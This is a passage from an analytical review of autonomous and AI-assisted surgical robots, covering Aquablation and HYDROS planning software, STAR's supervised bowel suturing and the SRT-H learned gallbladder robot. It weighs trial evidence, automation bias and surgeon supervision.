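The retreatment figures are harder to interpret because they favour TURP at three years and Aquablation at five. If the percentages refer to everyone treated, only one TURP patient had needed retreatment by three years, but eight had by five. The five-year count may well include treatments that the earlier one left out, such as drugs. Even taken at face value, the five-year figures are weak evidence that Aquablation lasts longer. Seven of 116 men needed retreatment after Aquablation and eight of 65 after TURP, and chance alone would produce a split like this about once in seven trials.

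WATER II followed 101 men with larger prostates (80 to 150 cm³) treated with Aquablation. Their symptoms improved and about 3% needed repeat surgery within three years, but the study had no TURP group for comparison.

### Bleeding

The waterjet makes no heat, so it can't seal blood vessels the way TURP's hot loop can. In WATER, one of the 116 Aquablation patients needed a transfusion. *A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation* gives a transfusion rate of 2.1 to 2.5% in studies that included larger prostates and less carefully selected patients. *The Utility of Tranexamic Acid in Endoscopic Surgeries for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia* gives a bleeding risk of around 10% in the first trials and about 2% now that surgeons seal the vessels with an electric loop afterwards. That paper doesn't define bleeding, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the transfusion rates.

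Surgeons did not always take this extra step. An evidence summary by NICE, which issues treatment guidance for the health service in England, describes a study in which surgeons used no electric sealing and instead relied on traction from a catheter for an average of 18 hours. NICE also lists an analysis of reports to the FDA's adverse-event database, in which 102 of 391 reports about three prostate treatments concerned the waterjet. A complication rate can't be calculated from this count without the number of operations.

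*Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia* reports that surgeons may now seal vessels at the bladder neck through an ordinary cystoscope after the robot finishes. The plan leaves this step to the surgeon, just as ROBODOC's plan left the muscle beside the hip to the surgeon.

### Contour or cutting method

Some of these results clearly come from the waterjet. It cuts much faster than a loop, and it causes more bleeding because it is cold. A randomised study of 20 patients supports the point about bleeding. In its preliminary results, patients who also received tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, lost less haemoglobin, although nobody had changed the shape of the cut.

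Aquablation's fast cutting hardly shortens the operation. Everything other than cutting takes 29 minutes in Aquablation and 9 minutes in TURP. Much of the surgeon's effort has moved from cutting to setting up, planning and controlling bleeding.

Ejaculatory function was probably better mainly because the contour is drawn to leave tissue around the verumontanum. A surgeon using a wire loop could try to leave the same tissue, but WATER did not test that approach. Cutting without heat may also have protected nearby structures.

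A later trial, *WATER III* (2026), compared Aquablation with laser enucleation, in which the surgeon uses a laser to peel out the enlarged inner part of the prostate. Retrograde ejaculation, in which semen goes into the bladder, affected 14.8% of men after Aquablation and 77.1% after laser surgery. But the operations differ in which tissue they remove and how they cut it, so this trial can't show which of these caused the difference either. Most patients had also chosen their treatment. According to the figures in Urology Times' *WATER III Aquablation achieves comparable outcomes to laser enucleation for BPH*, only 35 of the 98 Aquablation patients and 32 of the 88 laser patients were randomised. A trial in which surgeons used a loop to follow an Aquablation-style contour would be more informative.

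The robot may also make results depend less on the surgeon's manual skill. *WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update* reports that 14 of the 17 WATER centres had never performed Aquablation before. Their surgeons still had to learn to read the ultrasound and draw a good contour, and PROCEPT has since automated part of this work.

### What HYDROS proposes

In August 2024 the FDA cleared the second version, HYDROS, as substantially equivalent to AquaBeam. HYDROS has built-in ultrasound, a digital camera in the handpiece and an optional planning feature called FirstAssist AI. Even the technical summary that the FDA published with the decision was written by the manufacturer, PROCEPT, but it is fairly specific about what the software does.

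In the cross-section, the software marks the nozzle's position and the boundary of the prostate capsule, the gland's outer layer. In the lengthwise view, it places four landmarks: treatment start, bladder neck, mid-prostate and treatment end. The bladder neck is anatomy that another person could look for on the same image, whereas treatment start and end are decisions about how much tissue to remove. The software therefore proposes part of the instruction as well as identifying anatomy.

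The surgeon can adjust the landmarks, or leave the feature off and plan by hand. A physician must authorise the treatment. At first this could be done only on the surgeon's touchscreen, but FDA (2025) describes an update that also allows it with a button on the motor unit. The summaries mention no separate confirmation for each landmark.

HYDROS also lets surgeons change only the length of the verumontanum's protection zone, while AquaBeam let them change its orientation in the cross-section as well. This prevents a surgeon from turning the zone the wrong way, but also from turning it to suit unusual anatomy.

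PROCEPT tested the original HYDROS in simulated operations and on cadavers. The summary marks the AI tests "Pass" but gives no figure for how far the proposed landmarks were from the correct ones. The 2025 update introduced a new AI model to propose the same landmarks. In July 2026 the FDA cleared changes to the waterjet settings and wider use of automated registration. FDA (2026) again lists simulated-use and cadaver tests but no clinical data.

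The company's marketing goes further. PROCEPT BioRobotics' *Aquablation therapy* claims that FirstAssist AI "suggests an optimal treatment plan unique to each patient", but also calls the plan "surgeon-defined". The company's *The Next-Generation, AI-Powered, Robotic Platform For Aquablation Therapy* promises a "more accurate and consistent treatment plan". Greater consistency is plausible, as it is for automatic outlines in radiotherapy, but greater accuracy is a stronger claim, and the FDA summaries contain no numbers to support it.

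### No clear change in results

Urologists have compared 46 HYDROS patients with 46 similar AquaBeam patients. Urology Times' *Ravi Munver, MD, highlights study of first- and second-generation Aquablation systems* (2026) reports no significant difference in operating time, blood loss, complications or readmissions. At six months the median symptom score was 5 with HYDROS and 8 with AquaBeam, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.12). Urine flow was almost identical.

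The only significant difference was that the waterjet's second pass took about 20 seconds longer with HYDROS. Munver thought this probably reflected surgeons' greater confidence, thanks to better imaging and AI planning, but the study did not measure confidence. HYDROS changed the ultrasound, the camera and the planning software at once, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the AI was responsible. With so few patients, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

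Neither this report nor the FDA summaries state how often surgeons edit the software's proposals. An editing rate would be useful but hard to interpret by itself. If surgeons accepted 95% of proposals unchanged, it might be because the software is very good or because the surgeons aren't looking closely. To find out which, researchers could have surgeons draw some contours before seeing the software's version, or plant wrong landmarks in a simulator and count how many the surgeons correct.

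### Writing an instruction and approving one

A surgeon who draws the contour has to find the end of the treatment zone on the image before marking it. With HYDROS, the software proposes the line, and the surgeon has to decide whether it is wrong. If the line is 5 mm too close to the sphincter, it will look as neat as a correct one, and the surgeon can approve it without working out where it should be. The robot will then follow that line, even though the surgeon would have drawn it elsewhere.

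Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

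Choosing a grade differs from checking a line on an ultrasound image, so these percentages do not apply to HYDROS. They do suggest that experience reduces the problem without eliminating it. The wrong suggestions were also far more frequent than they should be in a commercial product, and surgeons who rarely see an error may be even less alert to one. Physicists who reviewed automatically generated radiotherapy plans also missed many planted errors, but those tests did not show whether they would have been more careful with a colleague's plan.

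The software's proposals may still be useful despite automation bias. Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons misplace an important landmark in 5% of the plans they draw and the software does so in 3%. Surgeons who approved every proposal would then have fewer wrong plans than before. If they caught two-thirds of the software's mistakes, only 1% of plans would be wrong. The case for HYDROS therefore depends on the software's error rate and the share of errors that surgeons catch, and PROCEPT's summaries give neither. It also depends on which cases the software gets wrong, because a program trained on past operations may do well on ordinary prostates and badly on unusual ones, where the surgeon most needs help.

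The surgeon's judgement would be more independent if the surgeon marked the landmarks first and the software then flagged any large disagreement. This would lose most of the convenience, and the surgeon and the software would still depend on the same ultrasound image, but a disagreement would at least make the surgeon look again.

### Follicles and needle targets

Two other robots also propose what to do, and reviewers grade both as more autonomous than AquaBeam. Venus Concept's ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplants. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* quotes the company's description of software that tracks each follicle, adjusts for the patient's movement and lines up the tool at the best angle. It also notes that the FDA summaries for ARTAS do not mention the AI features the company advertises.

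A hair transplant can involve hundreds or thousands of follicles, so a surgeon cannot sensibly review the choice of each one. The surgeon can instead judge the harvesting area and the general settings, and watch how the robot performs. This is reasonable because one badly chosen follicle does the patient very little harm, and the surgeon can see a run of poor choices and stop.

Biobot's Mona Lisa robot proposes where to take needle samples from a prostate that may contain cancer. The doctor can change the plan, and the robot then positions a needle guide and a stopper that limits the needle's depth. The plan is easier to review than one for ARTAS because it has few enough targets to examine one by one. The result is harder to check, because a needle that misses a tumour brings back healthy tissue, just as it would if there were no tumour.

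## STAR: suturing soft tissue under a surgeon's supervision

Sewing two ends of bowel together takes much longer than Aquablation's few minutes of cutting, and every stitch pulls the tissue into a slightly different shape. If the join, called an anastomosis, leaks, the contents of the bowel escape into the abdomen and can cause a dangerous infection.

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews these joins by itself while a person supervises. Engineers and surgeons at Children's National hospital in Washington and at Johns Hopkins University published two main studies of it. In the 2016 study it sewed bowel that lay outside the body, and in the 2022 study it worked inside the abdomen. Both studies used pigs and laboratory tissue, not patients.

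### A plan that goes out of date

ROBODOC could locate a femur with one rotation and one shift, but bowel changes shape as it moves. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists breathing, peristalsis (the bowel's own waves of contraction) and deformation among the obstacles to autonomous surgery.

Suppose a robot plans a stitch every 3 mm along a 30 mm edge of bowel, and the edge then stretches evenly to 36 mm. Rotating or shifting the old plan cannot line it up with the stretched tissue. If the plan is lined up at one end, the middle stitch is 3 mm out of place and the last one is 6 mm out.

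The robot therefore needs to measure the tissue repeatedly, and the supervisor needs to see the same tissue at the same time. Taylor considered this agreement between the robot's model and the surgeon's view very hard to achieve. Bowel also has few features that a camera can distinguish. Vision Systems Design's *Industry Solutions* explains that organ surfaces are usually smooth and look alike, and that blood may cover them.

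### Markers on the bowel

In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, Shademan, Decker and colleagues (2016) used markers that glow in near-infrared light, which a surgeon put on the edges of the bowel before the robot started. One camera tracked the markers, a second measured the surface in three dimensions, and a program planned a line of stitches between the markers. Surgeons also told the robot in advance how many stitches to make, how far apart to place them and how tightly to pull them, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous Robot Performs Successful Surgery On Living Pig*.

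A marker is an unusually direct instruction. It moves with the tissue, so nobody has to convert a point on an earlier scan into a position on the operating table. But the robot can't detect whether the surgeon has put the marker in the wrong place.

Researchers compared the robot with five surgeons who sewed pig bowel in open surgery, by laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) and with a da Vinci. Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* reports that the robot's stitches were more evenly spaced and that its joins withstood nearly twice as much pressure before leaking as hand-sewn ones. Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) quotes the researchers as finding no significant difference in needle-placement mistakes. The robot took 35 to 57 minutes, compared with eight minutes for open surgery, according to the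 trade site GlobalSpec.

Reports differ on how much help the robot needed. Strickland, in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, wrote that researchers intervened in about 40% of trials, for example by holding the thread, which would mean the robot finished most of its joins unaided. The more credible account is the team's second paper, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), which reports that 57.8% of stitches needed no adjustment. At that rate, if the adjustments fell at random, the robot would almost never have finished a 20-stitch join without help.

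Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington whom Strickland interviewed, called the study a breakthrough but objected that humans had placed the markers and that surgeons often join bowel with a stapler, which takes seconds. The team replied that it had picked the task to prove that a robot could handle soft tissue. That is a reasonable aim for an experiment, but it doesn't show whether a hospital would have any use for the robot.

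### Sewing between breaths

In the 2022 version, one robot arm holds a motorised suturing tool and another holds the cameras. The tool and cameras enter through openings in the abdomen. A surgeon first cuts the bowel, hangs the two ends side by side on threads that pass through the abdominal wall, and puts markers on the corners of the tissue.

When the operator asks for a plan, STAR measures the bowel's surface by projecting striped patterns onto it. It waits for the pause between breaths to do this, because movement would blur the measurement. It then plans stitches 3 mm apart, starting and ending at the markers. It offers two plans, one with even spacing and one with extra stitches in the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It also warns the operator if it predicts that the tool is likely to collide with the tissue at any stitch. The operator picks a plan, and the robot starts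 to sew.

In a preprint of the study, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, Saeidi (2021) calls this "conditional" autonomy, the name of Level 3 on the 2017 scale. It fits that level's definition because the software generates the options and a person chooses. But the two options differ only in the corners, so the robot has very little strategy of its own.

STAR waits for the tissue to return to position after each breath, whereas CyberKnife moves its beam with the patient's breathing. A neural network detects whether the tissue is still from the last two seconds of marker movement. The team trained it on 9,294 labelled examples from pig operations. It correctly detected both the start and the end of the pause in 92% of breaths on artificial bowel and 90% in live pigs. The best version of a simpler method, which measured how much the image changed between frames, achieved 76%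 on artificial bowel.

To arrive during a pause, the tool sets off at time

nT − d/v

where T is the length of one breathing cycle, d is the distance to the tissue, v is the robot's average speed, and n is the smallest whole number that puts the start in the future. At 14 breaths a minute, T is about 4.3 seconds. A tool that is 40 mm away and moves at 10 mm per second needs 4 seconds to get there. If the operator gives the command one second into the cycle, the tool can no longer reach the tissue by the end of that breath, so it waits and sets off at 2 × 4.3 − 4 = 4.6 seconds. It closes around the tissue, and the needle fires at the end of the following breath. The tissue keeps still for about 1.1 seconds and the needle takes 0.5, which leaves about 0.6 seconds to spare.

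After each stitch, an assistant clears the loose thread, the robot pulls the stitch tight, and the camera compares the markers with a picture from the start of the plan. If any marker has moved by more than 3 mm, STAR suggests a new plan. Otherwise it suggests continuing with the old one. Small movements add up because every comparison uses that same starting picture, so four shifts of 1 mm in the same direction lead STAR to suggest a new plan.

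The limit still allows a lot of movement. STAR aims to put each stitch 3 mm from the edge of the tissue, so if the edge shifts 2.5 mm the wrong way, the stitch may catch only 0.5 mm of bowel without any warning. The markers are also only at the corners, and the bowel between them can sag without moving them. If a marker comes loose and slides 5 mm, STAR will suggest a new plan, but the planned stitches will run to the loose marker. The operator's ordinary camera picture is a better check for this fault because it shows the edge of the bowel itself.

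Saeidi and colleagues want to do without markers, partly because regulators are unlikely to approve them easily for long-term use in patients. They trained two neural networks to find the corners of the bowel in the camera image, with an average error of 2.6 pixels. However, the 25 training pictures and 25 test pictures were taken alternately from one 45-second video of an artificial bowel, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a bleeding patient.

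### Even stitches on artificial bowel

Four surgeons from two Washington hospitals each sewed one artificial bowel by laparoscopy and one with a da Vinci, while STAR sewed five. A moving platform imitated breathing, and the testers pulled the tissue out of shape three times during each join. In the table below, a correction means that the operator repositioned STAR's needle, or that a surgeon inserted the needle and immediately withdrew it.

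| | STAR | da Vinci | Laparoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Stitch spacing (mean ± standard deviation) | 3.05 ± 0.80 mm | 1.58 ± 0.65 mm | 2.28 ± 1.04 mm |
| Variation in spacing, relative to the mean | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Distance from tissue edge | 3.05 ± 0.91 mm | 1.69 ± 0.55 mm | 2.02 ± 1.10 mm |
| Time | 55 ± 3 minutes | 32 ± 9 minutes | 51 ± 33 minutes |

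Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR was more consistent than the surgeons. Its spacing varied less relative to the mean, but in millimetres the da Vinci surgeons' spacing varied less. STAR does better on the relative measure because its stitches were almost twice as far apart. If the widest gap in a join decides whether it leaks, the da Vinci surgeons may well have done better, since a gap two standard deviations above their average is 2.9 mm, narrower than STAR's average gap. The surgeons also weren't aiming for 3 mm, because the team had told them to sew as they would in a patient.

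STAR's advantage over laparoscopy is clearer. The robot needed far fewer corrections, its spacing varied less by either measure, and the time it took was much more predictable. The paper's p-values are very small, but they come from counting each stitch separately, and only four surgeons did all the suturing that STAR was compared with.

STAR placed 83% of its 118 stitches correctly at the first attempt. The operator corrected the other 20 by an average of 3.1 mm. The causes were small errors in the plan or the tool's position, shallow bites, and corners that were hard to reach. Twelve of the 20 were at corners. If corrections fell at random, only about 1% of 24-stitch joins would need no correction.

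Replanning and supervision took 20 of STAR's 55 minutes. Without them, STAR would have been nearly as fast as the da Vinci, but they also let it handle tissue that moves.

### Four pigs and one comparison

The team then used STAR on four live pigs, and a surgeon sewed a fifth pig's bowel by laparoscopy. A week later the team removed the joins and pumped them up until they leaked or the pressure reached 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi), a limit that kept the tissue intact for examination under a microscope.

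| | Stitches | Corrections | Time | Leak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, pig 1 | 24 | 4 | 60 minutes | 0.23 psi |
| STAR, pig 2 | 17 | 7 | 56 minutes | 0.12 psi |
| STAR, pig 3 | 24 | 11 | 66 minutes | at least 1.2 psi |
| STAR, pig 4 | 21 | 7 | 67 minutes | at least 1.2 psi |
| Surgeon, pig 5 | 21 | 9 | 26 minutes | at least 1.2 psi |

Two of STAR's four joins leaked at a fifth or less of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood. Saeidi and colleagues report the average for the four, 0.69 psi, and conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on leaks. Their figures don't support this well, though one surgeon's result in one pig is also a weak basis for comparison. The weak joins caused no obvious illness. Both pigs that had them gained weight during the week, while the other two STAR pigs lost some. Healing looked the same under the microscope in all five pigs.

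Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance* quotes Axel Krieger, the study's senior author, as saying of the four animals that STAR "produced significantly better results than humans performing the same procedure". But the advantage over surgeons comes from the tests on artificial bowel. In the pigs, the operator corrected 29 of STAR's 86 stitches, and the surgeon repositioned the needle nine times in 21 stitches, a difference that chance could easily explain.

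"Without human guidance" is also wrong, because people helped STAR in the pig operations, and did more there than in the tests on artificial bowel, to protect the animals. The operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved every firing of the needle. The team also lowered the speed limits and cut back on plan options and replanning. A surgeon prepared the bowel and closed the abdomen afterwards. STAR's sewing took about one hour of a four-hour procedure.

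The corrections in the pigs averaged 3.9 mm and reached 8.2 mm, and half were at corners. Pigs of different sizes needed the openings in different places, which made some of the tissue hard to reach. The threads holding the bowel pulled on flexible skin, gas leaked from the abdomen, swollen tissue didn't fit in the tool's jaw, and the tool bent where it passed through the abdominal wall. Most of these problems are hard to reproduce on a bench. OR Manager's *Autonomous surgical robot makes strides in soft-tissue precision* (2025), which summarises a later article by the team, states that STAR placed nearly six stitches before needing a human correction. That matches the result in artificial bowel, but in the pigs STAR placed only about three stitches per correction.

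Even a perfect result in four pigs would be weak evidence about patients. If none of the joins leaked while the animals were alive, the true leak rate could still be as high as 60% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If, for illustration, 6% of patients had a leak after ordinary surgery and a robot could halve that, a trial would need about 750 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Saeidi and colleagues list blood supply, contamination and the surgeon's decisions among the things that affect a join, and uniform stitches don't change any of these.

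### What the supervisor can see and stop

STAR's operator watched a two-dimensional picture from the endoscope. Saeidi and colleagues considered this sufficient because the robot took the three-dimensional measurements. The operator could not see the picture while the endoscope projected stripes, because the stripes would have been confusing.

The operator's most important check was that both layers of bowel were in the tool's jaw before the needle fired, because STAR had no sensor for this. The force sensor on its arm could not isolate the force on the tissue, because it also picks up the tool pressing against the opening in the abdomen. The sensor gives six measurements, but there are at least seven unknown forces and torques. Visual inspection by the operator was therefore the main check on each stitch. The team plans to add sensors near the tip.

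Once fired, the needle goes through the tissue in half a second, too fast for anyone to see a mistake and stop it, so the operator has to catch any mistake before it fires. In the pigs, the needle did not fire until the operator approved, and the operator could take as long as they wanted. On the artificial bowel, the tool closed around the tissue and fired at the end of the next breath, which gave the operator about four seconds to look and object.

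Supervision took 10.2 minutes per pig, or about 28 seconds per stitch, including approvals and corrections. Saeidi and colleagues don't report how long each takeover took. Few experiments seem to have timed a surgeon taking control back from an automated robot, and the nearest measurements come from driving. Driving researchers measure takeover time from the moment the car signals the driver to take over until manual driving starts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) interprets that start as the driver's first conscious input. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), drivers took about 8 seconds on average, and 4.4 seconds with an interface that guided them through touch.

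These numbers don't apply directly to surgery. A car keeps moving while the driver gets ready, but STAR can stop between stitches and wait, so eight seconds doesn't matter if the only problem is a badly placed needle. It could matter if a blood vessel tore, because the bleeding would continue while the robot was stopped. STAR's operator could nudge the tool from a screen but had no handles for operating with it, so the surgeon would have to take the suturing tool out and put other instruments in. That would probably take much longer than the first conscious input. An experiment could measure this by staging a bleed in artificial tissue at an unexpected moment and timing how long surgeons take to control it.

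### Enhancing the surgeon instead

Supporters of supervised execution hope it will make results depend less on who operates and on that person's form that day. Saeidi and colleagues also expect it to reduce the surgeon's workload. Both hopes are plausible, because a robot doesn't tire over a long row of stitches and STAR's times on the artificial bowel hardly varied. But the study didn't measure how tired or strained the operator was, and checking every stitch for an hour may also be tiring.

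In *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (2021), Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues argue that research should aim to enhance surgeons instead of replacing their hands. They want robots that measure the surgeon's instrument movements, eye movements or muscle activity, compare them with a model of good surgery, and give guidance during the operation. They write that current robots can't deal with the unexpected as a person can, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when an autonomous robot harms a patient. They searched the literature up to March 2021 and found no study of how full or partial autonomy affects patient outcomes.

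That last point applies only to automation in robot-assisted laparoscopic surgery, which is what their search covered. There was already evidence outside that field, including Honl and colleagues' randomised trial of ROBODOC in 2003, which is a warning about autonomy, and the WATER trial of Aquablation, which is fairly encouraging.

Some evidence supports enhancement. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* describes a study in which software restricted the instruments' movement to guide surgeons through the looping step of a delicate stitch. The surgeons finished faster and with less physical effort. An ordinary surgeon-controlled robot can also help. In *Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon cognitive load*, surgeons who joined stomach to bowel with a robot placed stitches more accurately than in conventional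 laparoscopy and found the work less demanding. Surgeons may therefore be able to get some of the benefits STAR promises while still controlling the needle themselves.

But none of this shows that patients do better either, and RACER-Knee found no benefit in function from Mako, a robot of the kind Battaglia and colleagues favour. Their proposal also depends on the robot comparing the surgeon with a standard of surgical expertise, and they acknowledge that no agreed standard exists. Even the definition of a good stitch that STAR needs is hard to write, and a robot that coaches a surgeon through a whole operation would need a definition of good surgery.

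Battaglia and colleagues object to taking the surgeon out of the loop, but STAR's operator was always in it, so the two sides are closer than the word "autonomy" suggests. They still disagree about whether a surgeon who watches and approves will catch what a surgeon with hands on the instruments would have felt or noticed. Settling this will require experiments on supervision, and the field has few of them.

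Evidence from patients on autonomous suturing still seems to be lacking, as it was in 2021. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, still class most commercial surgical robots as Level 0 and list clinical validation among the open problems. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still cites STAR's operations on four pigs as the most advanced preclinical example of a robot performing part of an operation by itself. Krieger's group has since turned to a robot that learns from recorded demonstrations. Krieger said in Medical Design Briefs' *Autonomous Surgery* that this robot had so far operated only on tissue from a butcher's shop, and that live animals would come next.

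## SRT-H: a learned surgical robot instructed in words

SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), which Krieger's group built after STAR, uses two neural networks to control a da Vinci robot. One follows the operation through the camera and issues short instructions in English, and the other turns each instruction into movement. Both learned from recordings of people doing the same procedure, and the system has no written plan of where its clips and cuts should go. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal without human intervention on eight out of eight organs from dead pigs.

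### Learning from recordings

In imitation learning, a person operates the robot by hand while a computer records the camera pictures and the robot's movements. Each moment of the recording supplies one example, made up of a picture and the movement that the person made next. Training adjusts the network until its own movements match the person's as closely as possible. In its simplest form, this means making

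(1/N) · Σ ‖π(oₖ) − aₖ‖

as small as possible, where oₖ is the picture at moment k, aₖ is the person's next movement, N is the number of examples and π is the network. Engineers call the trained network a policy. Nothing in the formula refers to a gallbladder or a safe cut. The network learns to do what people did when the picture looked similar.

Training a robot on recordings of people works badly if the people rarely made mistakes. Suppose every recording shows the clip applier approaching the middle of a tube. If the robot drifts 3 mm to the left, it gets a picture unlike any in its training, and it may continue straight down and miss. Each error makes the next picture less like the training pictures, so errors tend to grow. One remedy is to also record people deliberately starting from a bad position and correcting it.

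Another difficulty is that the da Vinci's sensors give only an approximate position for the instrument tips. *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)* (2024), which describes the robot's predecessor, reports that policies trained to output positions in the robot's coordinates almost always failed at lifting tissue, handing over a needle and tying knots. The solution was to output movements relative to the tool's current position. If the robot's position reading is 5 mm out, a command to go to a particular coordinate will miss by 5 mm, but a command to move 10 mm to the left will still be nearly right.

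SRT-H therefore needs no registration, a source of hidden error in ROBODOC and Mako. But it also has no plan in fixed coordinates, so nobody can check beforehand where the robot will go.

### Eighteen thousand demonstrations

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings, which come from 34 pig gallbladders and consist of 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, about 20 hours in all. A news summary, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, gives roughly 16,000 demonstrations and 17 hours, perhaps because the team trained on only part of the data.

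Hansen and colleagues report that the robot learned from two research assistants who had no clinical jobs and whom a surgical resident had trained. One of them supplied 94% of the demonstrations, so the robot mostly learned one person's way of placing clips. Krieger, however, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the method learns from watching expert surgeons.

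The job has 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it between the clips, then does the same to the right tube. It returns to a starting position after each clip or cut. The left tube is usually the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the right one is usually the cystic artery.

People had already done some of the most important work by dissecting the tissue until the duct and artery were clearly visible. A third robot arm held the organ upright and still. People also excluded about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct or branched. The recordings therefore only show ducts and arteries that are separate and already exposed.

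### Two policies and eight gallbladders

Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope. It outputs the next task, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The flag determines whether the low-level policy receives the task or the correction. The low-level policy uses that instruction, along with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments, to generate about two seconds of movement. A person can override the system by voice or touchscreen, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

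The corrections matter because the operation involves many tasks. If each of 17 tasks succeeded 95% of the time and any failure ended the operation, only 42% of operations would succeed. If the robot could notice each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, 96% would succeed.

ZME Science reports that SRT-H corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show it missing a grasp, overshooting with the clip applier, and approaching both tubes at once before the high-level policy redirects it to one. Eight successes in a row are impressive for a task this long, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 37% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

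People loaded the clips and changed the instruments. The robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said the team had deliberately run the robot slowly so that people could intervene, and that they had compared it with only one surgeon. In that comparison, the surgeon and the robot made the movements without clipping or cutting, so that both could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore can't show whose clips would have held better.

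The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing. The team used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot performed well although its training had included nothing similar. The cameras on the instruments are currently too bulky for keyhole surgery. *SutureBot* (2025), a paper on learned suturing, also points out that the gallbladder tasks require less dexterity than suturing.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Kim and colleagues tested versions without the corrective instructions, without the instrument cameras, and without the extra training that refines the high-level policy's instructions while the robot runs. They also tested a single network with no separate instructions. They conclude that the two-level design makes the robot better at recovering from bad positions. This supports the choice to record mistakes on purpose and fits the arithmetic above. It doesn't show that the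 robot is better at recognising anatomy, since people had made sure the anatomy was easy to recognise.

### What "left tube" leaves open

ROBODOC's surgeon gave the robot an implant shape and six numbers. An instruction to SRT-H, such as "clip the left tube", contains no numbers, and the robot learned most of what it means from the recordings it was trained on.

"Left" refers to the camera picture, so the phrase identifies the cystic duct only if the camera and the organ are in their usual positions. Confusing the duct with the artery might not matter much, because the robot will clip and cut both. Mistaking a third structure for either of them would be far worse. The common bile duct, for example, drains the liver and has to stay intact. In the experiment, the people who dissected and selected the organs ruled out this mistake, which the phrase alone can't do.

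The verbal instructions don't specify where to place each clip or how firmly to close the instrument. In the recordings, the first clip goes at the bottom of the tube, the second close to it and the third at the top, but the phrase "second clip" doesn't give a distance in millimetres. Most of the recorded cuts stop before the scissors close because the assistants wanted to reuse the tissue, so the team calculated the final closing movement and added it to the data.

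The researchers took the task labels from the names of the folders that held the recordings, so "clip the left tube" means something like "do what people did in this folder's recordings". With 17 tasks and 18 kinds of correction, the instructions are unlikely to be confused with one another. A surgeon who used other words, or used the same words for an organ unlike those in the recordings, would have less reason to expect the right result.

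Unlike a coordinate, a phrase can remain correct when the tissue moves. If the gallbladder sags, "the left tube" still refers to the same tube. A supervisor can also read and object to an instruction much more easily than a stream of joint angles. However, the instruction shows only what the low-level policy received, not what it will do. The instruction may well have been correct when the clip applier closed in on both tubes.

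Corrections such as "move the left gripper closer to me" don't specify a distance, but this is a smaller problem because the robot moves for a few seconds and the person can then look at the result and repeat the order. This resembles teleoperation with slower and coarser instructions. Nobody intervened in the eight operations, so they don't show how well a surgeon's spoken corrections would work.

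The high-level policy chose the right task 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. It made a decision every three seconds, so 95% accuracy means about one wrong flag a minute. The robot could succeed anyway because most wrong instructions last only until the next decision, and a gripper that has moved the wrong way can move back. A cut can't be undone, so it would make sense to require a surgeon's approval before each one, as STAR's team did in pigs before each firing of the needle.

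The high-level policy also acts as a check on the low-level one, and the videos show it detecting real mistakes. But the check is only partly independent, because both policies were trained on the same organs and depend on the endoscope. Their outputs can differ on whether a clip is in the right place. But if an unusual artery looks like a duct in the endoscope image, both policies are likely to misidentify it, and the check would then miss the error.

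### Appendectomies in live rabbits

A newer learned policy, described in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), has operated on living animals. The researchers attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal, totalling 135 minutes, on four live rabbits. The policy then controlled two general-purpose robot arms that operated on four other rabbits with an instrument that cuts with electric current.

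The policy completed three of the four operations. Each took 15 to 34 seconds from the first approach to the cut, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments during that time. When the policy took over in the fourth rabbit, a program that enforces the arm's joint limits stopped the robot, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. Three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%.

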